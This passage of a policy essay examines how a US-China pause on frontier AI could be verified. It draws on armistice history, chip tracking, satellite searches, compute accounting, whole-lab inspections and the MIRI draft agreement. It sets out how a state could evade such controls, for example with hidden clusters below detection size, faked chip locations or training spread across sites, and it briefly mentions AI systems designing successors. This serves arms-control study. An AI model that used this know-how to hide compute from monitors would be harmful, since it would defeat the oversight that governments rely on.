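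But in every case on MIRI's list the threat was an enemy with an army. MIRI accepts that critics could call the AI threat unclear and not truly external, but expects the threat to become clearer with time. In the Chinese example, even an invasion did not keep the two sides together. Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, while Japan still occupied much of the country.

Coalitions also differ from a pause in how members cheat. An ally cheats by doing too little of the fighting, which the others can usually see, while a party to an AI pause would cheat by secretly doing forbidden work. Coalitions may therefore better explain why rivals would agree to stop, but armistices remain the better guide to monitoring them afterwards.

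In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two would share warnings and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Sheehan would welcome binding agreements but would not wait for them. He would even share with an adversary a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

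This plan suits the politics of 2026 because neither side has to be hurting or trust the other. It is also close to what the two governments say they are doing. But each country would take only the precautions it already considered worthwhile, so the plan would do little once safety required giving up a lead. Sheehan concedes that it may be insufficient.

He also insists that the United States should not loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese work on safety, because a government that does the work only as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. That makes sense for research, which depends on real effort. But a halt to large training runs depends less on enthusiasm, and the side that is behind may demand something in return. Egypt recovered land and oil fields in the Sinai deals. China would probably ask for chips, which would help it catch up if the pause later collapsed.

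## Could a breach of an AI pause be detected in time?

Monitors of an AI pause could probably find a forbidden training run in a very large data centre, but they could easily miss one on a few thousand chips. A run of that size could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft agreement within days.

A secret training run, unlike gunfire across a ceasefire line, gives the rival state no immediate sign of a breach. Monitoring an AI pause is therefore closer to monitoring the Korean armistice's ban on reinforcements, where inspectors had to infer a hidden build-up from deliveries and paperwork. A trained model would be harder to find than the jets smuggled into Korea, because it fits on a portable drive, while the jets eventually had to stand on an airfield where the other side might count them.

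Some breaches would be visible. A government could announce that it was resuming, as Moscow did with nuclear tests in 1961, or a company could release a model better than the permitted methods could explain. Scher suggests that outside testers look for such unexplained gains. But they can test only the models they receive, after training is over, so earlier warning has to come from chips, buildings, records and people.

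| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 | Closest armistice practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many new chips exist and who first bought them | Usable now, but weak after the first sale | Korea's ports of entry |
| Chip counts at declared data centres | Whether the listed chips are still there | Usable now, if inspectors can enter | Korea's replacement reports |
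| Satellite images, heat and power use | Where large sites are | In use for large sites | American flights over the Sinai |
| Records of chip use | Whether the work done fits the rules | Mostly still in research | Freight documents at the ports |
| On-chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Demonstrated, not yet required | Shared ground sensors in the Sinai |
| Inspectors inside laboratories | Code, experiments and plans | Usable now, with consent | Teams stationed at the ports |
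| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects with little physical trace | Usable now | Canadian interviews with captured soldiers in Vietnam |
| Challenge inspections | Whether a suspected site holds hidden chips | Usable once both sides agree | Korea's mobile teams |

### The terms of the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give each government 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are. Each government would give a joint technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

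These rules would close two gaps in the Korean armistice. It had no opening inventory, and the UN Command lost track of the worn-out equipment it was entitled to replace.

Monitoring at declared sites would be continuous. The draft allows resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If the technical body could not establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

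For undeclared sites, the draft relies on intelligence and challenge inspections. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the agreement's council, up to 20 times a year. But the United States and China would each have a veto on that council, which is a serious weakness because either could block an inspection of its own territory. In Korea, Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the search at Uiju even without a formal veto.

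Removing the veto would help, though perhaps not enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of another, which the inspected state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever requested one.

American officials first wanted twenty visits a year for the nuclear test ban. That many would cover few of the places that could hold AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could not search at random, so intelligence agencies would have to tell them where to look. The draft accepts this and has the technical body pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered, much as the Americans in the Sinai sent both sides the same report.

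### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to monitor. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared data centre, and any factory they could not track would have to stop making them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today because few firms make advanced chips and a factory for them would be too large and complex to build in secret. Inspectors would therefore have only a handful of plants to watch, whereas weapons could enter North Korea anywhere along its border with China. China's chip plants would have to admit inspectors too.

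Sales records are less reliable, because the manufacturer's records identify the first buyer, but the chips may then change hands or cross a border. On 3 December, senators questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China and about sales to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had already admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips ended up in China, and said the company had not known, according to Gioino (2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

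Investigating a suspected breach afterwards is slow. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled from press reports, dates the first American inquiry into Megaspeed to 2024 and lists no public charges by 1 December 2026. Megaspeed may have done nothing wrong, but the case shows that two years of inquiry may not produce a public finding about where chips went.

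A location check would let monitors track chips after they are sold. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100.

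In November 2026 the US Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act, which could require location checks on exported chips. The American semiconductor industry association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

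The bill would also let the Commerce Department require periodic audits instead of location signals, and would give it up to a year to impose either. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence first. Inspectors at North Korea's ports faced the same problem because they had to announce their checks.

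Location checks would probably work better against smugglers than against a government. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips could withstand a determined state, and owners of older chips could decline to install the software. A chip's response also depends on a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. If a chip stopped responding, inspectors would still have a reason to ask where it was.

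Chips already sold are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are linked to a particular company. Another 1.12 million are in China without a named owner, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues guess that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

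If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for old ones only once, when the pause began. Any hidden chips they missed would gradually fail, since chips typically last only a few years. If the pause survived its first years, this part of verification would become easier, though other parts would not.

### Searching for data centres

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and large data centres need conspicuous equipment to remove it. Satellites can photograph that equipment without the host country's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on building permits and company statements.

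Private researchers working mostly from public sources can already find much of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of it. Koopmanschap and Barten had said an earlier version covered 15% of the world's frontier chips. Part of the difference may come from measuring compute instead of chips, but the researchers have clearly made progress.

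Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) in its test images but missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like that of many hospitals and hotels. The 10-megawatt figure comes from this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government hiding chips could keep a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undiscovered, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

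Electricity records have a similar limit. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. But a smaller site might draw ten megawatts, which is also a normal load for a factory, and a utility cannot tell the two apart from meter readings.

A photograph also shows much less about a data centre than about an army. In the Sinai, a tank in the wrong place was itself a violation, whereas a data centre is legal until somebody misuses it. Outsiders may not even know who is using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that AI companies' deals to rent particular sites are sometimes secret.

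Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips and to search for buildings only as a supplement. They add that better methods of training AI across several sites could let many small data centres work as one large one, so an inspector who looked only for big buildings might miss a training run.

### How complete must a chip count be?

The time an undeclared cluster needs to reach a training limit follows from a simple formula:

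time = limit ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Using the shorter, less precise numbers now common in training, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twice its usual rating. At 50% utilization that comes to 10¹⁵ a second. For the draft's cap of 16 chips and its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula gives:

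10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

A cluster of 5,000 chips would need 2.3 days. The table also shows how long each cluster would need to match the training run for Grok 4, the largest in Epoch AI's records, assuming it had enough memory to train a model that large.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | When the draft's authors expect governments to have registered it |
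|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 117 days | 160 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Day 10 |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1.6 years | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days | Day 1 |

Most of the dates in the last column fall just before a cluster of the corresponding size could reach the limit. The 5,000-chip cluster is an exception, since it could cross the limit a week before anyone registered it. The timetable is also hard to reconcile with the draft's text, which allows 120 days to find every cluster above the cap, although the smallest are expected to take until the second year.

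The same formula gives the number of chips that could safely stay hidden. Suppose the two governments wanted a secret run to take at least a year to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. Then no hidden cluster could have more than about 32 chips, fewer than two in every million of the world's frontier chips. No inventory of 20 million chips in dozens of countries is likely to be that accurate. A count that missed only 1% of the 1.12 million chips in China without a named owner would leave 11,200 hidden, enough to reach the limit in about a day.

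The count could be less exact if the aim were only to prevent a secret run on the scale of Grok 4, which would take around 16,000 hidden chips a full year. But that number is still less than 0.1% of the world's stock, and many newer chips are faster than the H100. These figures also assume the worst case, in which one owner holds all the missing chips in one place. Chips scattered among hundreds of universities and small firms would be much less dangerous.

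A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be a breach but hardly a catastrophe in itself. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute, and the draft's limit was deliberately set below the level its drafters considered dangerous, to leave a margin for error. A higher limit would be easier to verify. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 5,000 hidden chips more than six years. But that limit is twice the compute used for Grok 4, so it would permit every training run in Epoch AI's records. Negotiators would have to choose between a strict limit that a small hidden cluster could break and a loose one that inspectors could enforce but that might allow dangerous models.

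The formal complaints procedure would be slow by comparison. The draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself, and once the council had agreed to send inspectors, they could wait another 24 hours at the gate. A 5,000-chip cluster could pass the limit twice in that time. Inspectors could still find the chips even if the operators had deleted everything on them. This is one reason to make an undeclared cluster a violation whatever it has been computing, as the draft does.

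### Checking what declared chips are doing

Declared data centres raise the same problem of speed. The site at New Carlisle in Indiana has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 24 minutes. UN teams in the Sinai inspected the limited-force zones every two weeks, which was often enough to monitor tanks. Inspectors who visited a data centre of this size every two weeks could confirm only that the chips were still there.

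Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator records everything the chips do, inspectors verify enough of the record, and the two sides check whether the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would need to account for more than 96% of them to rule out such a run, and more than 99.9% at New Carlisle.

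Inspectors could check the records by repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a separate data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device on every cable into and out of a data centre to compute a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later ask for the original data, check it against the hash and test it for violations at a facility designed to protect secrets. Inspectors at the northern ports in Korea had no such independent record. The system would make it hard to send the results of a secret run out by cable, but it is still a proposal.

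Slower cables between groups of chips may be more practical. Chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. If engineers limited the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, each group could still run finished models, but the groups could not easily combine for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the site. The limit would fail if someone found an efficient way to train over slow connections, which is why the MIRI draft would restrict research into such methods.

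More automatic systems will take longer. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that controls built into the chips and able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the sites, or operators would have to turn off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja argue that governments don't need to wait for any of this technology. Under their proposal, called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this information, so giving inspectors access would be fairly simple. Inspectors could use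 AI systems to search the records for signs of a breach.

This would let governments verify compliance with rules that can't be checked by counting chips. Inspectors could identify the jobs using the most compute and ask whether any were part of an AI system's attempt to design its successor. They could also see which abilities a company was trying to improve in post-training.

Choussat and Khoja compare the plan to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads by hand at each other's bases. The comparison supports their claim that rivals can admit inspectors to very sensitive places. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would understand what they found, because a warhead is easier to recognise than a forbidden idea in a large body of code. Inspectors would also depend on the company's own logs. They would learn a great deal about their rival's technology, which may decide whether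 either government accepts them.

Whole-lab inspection works only at companies the inspectors know about. Choussat and Khoja expect to find other projects by comparing manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, and then checking satellite images and electricity use. They have high confidence in this method. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of a million untraced chips suggests that Choussat and Khoja are too optimistic, at least for the first years of a pause.

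### Can anyone verify a ban on research?

A research ban would be the hardest part of a pause to verify. In a 2025 study that Scher cites, Peter Barnett found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s, which is half the draft's cap. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

AI researchers are easier to find than the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably tens of thousands of people at most could contribute to frontier research. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations whose permitted work is close to what is forbidden.

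Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify a research ban includes polygraphs, sting operations, and AI systems that review a company's code and report only possible violations. For secret projects, Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising. The United States already pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, but a Chinese engineer would still take a much greater risk than an American accountant. The draft also raises the concern that governments would see payments as bribing their citizens to betray them.

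Monitors could also try to detect forbidden research when it is put to use, since a secret team might eventually need a large cluster to test or apply what it had found. Inspectors could review the code for every sizeable training run at declared data centres and look for methods that nobody had published or approved. The American stations in the Sinai similarly watched the mountain passes, which an attacking army would probably have needed to use. This check would miss a project with enough hidden chips of its own.

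Many researchers would stop frontier research if it became illegal. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A drop that large seems more plausible for companies and universities, which need investors and publications, than for a secret project that a government had ordered.

AI systems that can do research would weaken most of these methods. Interviews and whistleblowers are useful because a large project normally needs many people, and some of them may talk. If AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, a government could involve far fewer people. Scher concludes that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project needs only compute, which makes hidden data centres the most difficult problem.

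### Limits that get harder to check

Better algorithms can also make a chip count less useful, even if the number of hidden chips stays the same. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model equal to Grok 4 would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, and a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips could train it in about six weeks instead of more than three years. A research ban would slow this progress, but nobody knows by how much.

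A hidden cluster could also get around a pause without training anything, by running an existing model for longer on each problem or by running many copies. The MIRI draft also caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes. The weights of the best openly available models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so a cluster that obeyed the cap could probably still run one. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were clearly capable of speeding up AI research very much. Once models can do so, a pause has to restrict running them too, as Barnett argued.

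The draft lets its technical body lower the cap if circumstances change. To keep pace with a threefold annual gain, the cap of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three. By then inspectors would have to track individual chips, and eventually ordinary computers in homes and offices.

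## Who could inspect and judge without becoming a spy?

Inspectors who track individual chips, read a company's code and interview its researchers also learn things unrelated to a pause, which their own government could use. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. No country or agency could easily convince both the United States and China that it would be fair and keep their secrets. An AI inspectorate would therefore probably work best if it measured a few agreed quantities and left the verdict to the two governments.

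### Enough openness, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. Monitoring has to make discovery so likely that cheating is not worth trying, which they call the transparency requirement. Under what they call the security requirement, it must not reveal so much else that the watching state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If proving compliance takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides cannot make a deal.

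Leaving out the discount on future gains, the transparency requirement is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, G is how much better success is for the cheater than punishment, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose S is 10, G is 100 and k is 1 (the numbers are invented). If a secret effort has a 5% chance of succeeding each month, monitors need about a 37% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 10%, they need an 89% chance. A training run takes weeks or months, while a battleship took years to build, so monitors of a pause would have to be very reliable. The formula may understate how reliable they must be, because Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state reveals its strength at once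 to bargain with it, whereas a government with a secret AI model might prefer to use it quietly.

The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow full access without harming its security. But as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out, adversaries must first be willing in principle to make a deal, and better inspections would not make them willing.

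The theory fits several historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They never limited armies or air forces, because inspectors would have been needed to check those limits. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were. France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

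The same problem misled the United States in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that office, because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Repeated refusals at the same few sites were a useful warning in eastern Ukraine, but, as in Iraq, they can also come from a government that is complying and has something else to protect.

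The most encouraging case is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. It later proposed intrusive inspection of a single production plant, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections, so the sensor does not fully explain the agreement.

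### One building, several kinds of work

No sensor can yet do the same for a data centre. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that no training run had passed the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the cluster had, how the operator had connected them, how busy they were and what they were computing. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did secret work.

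Exempting the secret work would leave a large gap. If a data centre had the equivalent of 50,000 H100s and reserved 15% of them for the armed forces, those 7,500 chips would provide 5.4 million chip-hours a month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so the exempt chips could complete 19 such runs a month.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines how this kind of overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley borrows their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has an obvious purpose, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An AI data centre is as easy to spot as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to determine as a fermenter's.

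The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran handled a similar problem by monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants closely but leaving out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice because inspections there could have given the United States a list of targets. Iran still could not build a bomb without material from the kinds of plant that inspectors watched. But a military data centre needs only electricity once it has its chips, so exempting it from inspection under an AI pause would be far riskier.

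*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests the reverse, which is to monitor the compute used for military AI and leave general-purpose models alone. That would avoid a fight with the companies, but it would send inspectors to the places with the most secrets and miss the firms that do most frontier training.

A better option is to separate the work physically. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes fewer secrets. This would cost little for new sites but could be expensive for existing ones. The military's AI chips would still need monitoring, but inspectors could agree special procedures for a few sites instead of encountering secret work at every site.

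### Why better instruments may not settle the doubt

Daley argues that better analysis could make an agreement harder to reach. Software that can spot a forbidden training run in records of power use and network traffic can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected government must consider what its rival could extract from the same records years later with better AI, so it hands over less. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter proof. Such proof requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

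Daley illustrates such doubt with the nuclear test ban talks, in which the two sides never agreed whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. A bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity shakes the ground less, so a country might disguise a test this way. Nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

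The agreement Daley analyses would only require each side to declare large training runs in advance. A pause would put more at risk, because the side that complied would give up progress. It would also somewhat reduce the fear of spying, since stopped experiments produce no new results to steal. Existing models and training methods would still be worth stealing.

The cycle is plausible, but Daley does not show that it must keep escalating. In the missile talks, a narrower inspection reduced the fear of spying and still gave enough assurance. Whether the cycle escalates depends on how much each new measurement reveals about compliance and how much it reveals about everything else.

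Daley therefore wants monitoring to have what he calls "filterability". The system would report whether the inspected government was complying and withhold everything else, and that government could check what the system had collected, kept and disclosed. Before anyone relied on it, experts would test how much information it leaked when someone queried it repeatedly or combined its answers with other data.

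Much of this remains unproven. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls the idea that filtering could protect frontier AI data centres from a hostile state conjecture. Filters also cannot limit what a government learns from its own satellites and spies. Daley wants the two countries to start joint tests before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists took two decades to develop the monitoring system for the later comprehensive test ban, which is far too long for AI.

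The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues takes nearly the opposite approach. Its unfiltered reports protect each side from an inspector who hides evidence, but they also give the rival intelligence from every inspection. Filtering the reports would reduce that risk, but a government would then have to trust that the filter had not removed evidence of a breach.

### Three ways to check a claim

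*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems. A team of Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. It first turns broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These rely, roughly, on people, mathematics and equipment. Proposals by other researchers show what each might involve.

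Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider accredited outside auditors as one possible kind of verifier for American export controls, and think their methods could also help monitor international agreements. An auditor of a pause might visit a data centre, compare its chips with the declared list and examine its usage records. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes standard verification records that would list the commitment, the assessing body, the scope of the tests, the findings and the remaining risks. Such a record could reveal few secrets, but the auditor would have seen many more, and the host would have to trust the auditor not to disclose them.

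Cryptography can reduce that dependence. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without revealing the data. A company could thus show a rival government that its records contained no training run above the limit, while revealing nothing about its models. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case, so the idea has support among both Chinese and American researchers. However, a company could produce a valid proof from records that left out an entire cluster.

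Physical infrastructure could make those records harder to falsify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, says some agreements would need major investment in it. One example is a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, that would rerun samples of the declared work. It would only need to report whether the results matched, but its machines would handle the company's code and sometimes its weights, so a single undetected flaw could expose far more than an auditor could remember. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by amodo, lists proof of secure erasure among the supporting technologies. This would show that a machine had deleted what it was given to check.

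Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concludes that states could not confidently verify rules on large-scale AI without significant research progress. Audits are the exception because people can carry them out now, but they are also the approach most exposed to ordinary spying.

### Who is neutral?

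Somebody has to run the monitoring tools and interpret the results. In the simplest arrangement, each government would inspect its own companies and report to the other. Scientific advisers to the United Nations, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), accept that self-reporting by developers has a place but say it cannot replace external checks. The same surely applies to rival governments. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

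That leaves four candidates, each with a counterpart in the history of armistices.

| Candidate | Closest armistice body | Fault it would inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint US-China commission | Korea's Military Armistice Commission | Neither side can obtain a finding that the other opposes |
| Inspectors from third states | Korea's Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission | Members defend the side that nominated them |
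| International agency | The UN-chaired Mixed Armistice Commissions | A government that expects to lose stops attending |
| Shared technical system | The American sensors in the Sinai | An alarm means little until a person investigates it |

A joint commission would not need neutrals, but every inspector would work for one of the rival governments. It would need officials in both capitals who understood the technology and could speak for their governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject, from the internet regulator to the army, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. It predicts that separate technical and political channels will develop over at least one to two years. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September might become one of them.

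Neutral inspectors would be hard to find. In Korea, "neutral" meant only that a country had sent no combat troops. A similar test for AI might admit any country that trains no frontier models, but many of these countries depend on one or both rivals. A country that wants large data centres usually needs Nvidia's chips, whose export the US government can block, and many such countries also rely on trade with China.

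Countries with less at stake in AI tend to have fewer people who could recognise a forbidden training run. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for verification. That would train inspectors before they were needed. But several of the best-equipped countries, such as Britain and Japan, are American allies, so Beijing would probably want inspectors from elsewhere as well.

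Honest inspectors could still leak secrets. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off between transparency and security by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the rival could not penetrate it. They might trust a small neutral country to be impartial but not to be secure, because American and Chinese intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to hack or recruit its inspectors. Filtering the information inspectors receive would help by limiting what they could leak.

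An international agency could provide permanent staff and common procedures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the IAEA as one model, describing how it combines accounts of declared nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. Environmental sampling has no obvious AI equivalent, because a finished training run leaves no particles for inspectors to collect.

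The two powers would also have to agree on who controlled the agency. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, note that the United States and China disagree about how large a role the United Nations should have. If the Security Council had to renew the agency's mandate regularly, either country could end it abruptly with a veto, much as Russia ended the monitoring mission in Ukraine by refusing to extend it.

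A shared technical system has no loyalties, although its designers might. In the Sinai, people had to pick out the few real violations from a great many alarms. Automatic monitors in data centres would also produce puzzling signals, for example when a meter failed or someone forgot to record a job. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI might review sensitive material without passing it on, if it becomes capable and safe enough. The two governments would then have to agree on whose model to use. They would also be relying on an AI system's judgement during a pause they had adopted partly because they could not trust such systems.

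### Separating facts from verdicts

None of the four candidates has to do all the inspecting and judging. Daley proposes that a jointly governed technical secretariat receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when it finds a discrepancy. He leaves open who would judge ambiguous evidence.

The inspectorate could fill that gap by voting on where to look but not on who is guilty. Each inspection team could have an American member, a Chinese member and a third whom both governments accepted. Either government could order a fixed number of inspections a year without a vote, and a majority of the team could approve more. This would remove the veto in MIRI's draft. The host could cover equipment unrelated to the suspected breach, as long as the team could still determine whether the breach had occurred.

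Both governments would receive the agreed measurements at the same moment, along with a signed statement from each inspector. Nobody could vote on, block or edit these findings. The agreement would define the clearest breaches by numbers, such as an undeclared cluster above the cap. Less clear cases would go to a joint political commission, where the two governments could argue about them without a deciding vote.

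This arrangement would lack the authority of a formal verdict. That is a loss if other states need a verdict before they will act, but a majority ruling is unlikely to make the United States or China obey. Such a ruling could also give the losing side a reason to expel the inspectors, whose future reports would probably be more useful to the other side than a single judgement in its favour.

Separating facts from verdicts would work best for chip counts and totals of computing operations. Even those need records that both sides accepted before the dispute began, which the inspectors at Uiju in Korea did not have. The separation would be much harder to maintain for a research ban. No instrument can detect whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or more capable, so somebody would have to judge the researchers' purpose, and the American and Chinese inspectors might well disagree.

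Reports without verdicts can also be too vague to matter, as the daily counts of explosions in Ukraine often were. Inspectors of an AI pause would usually have an advantage, because a data centre has an owner and stands on some government's territory, so identifying the site also identifies the government that has to answer for it. They would lose this advantage if someone spread a training run across rented chips in several countries.

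## How long could an AI pause hold?

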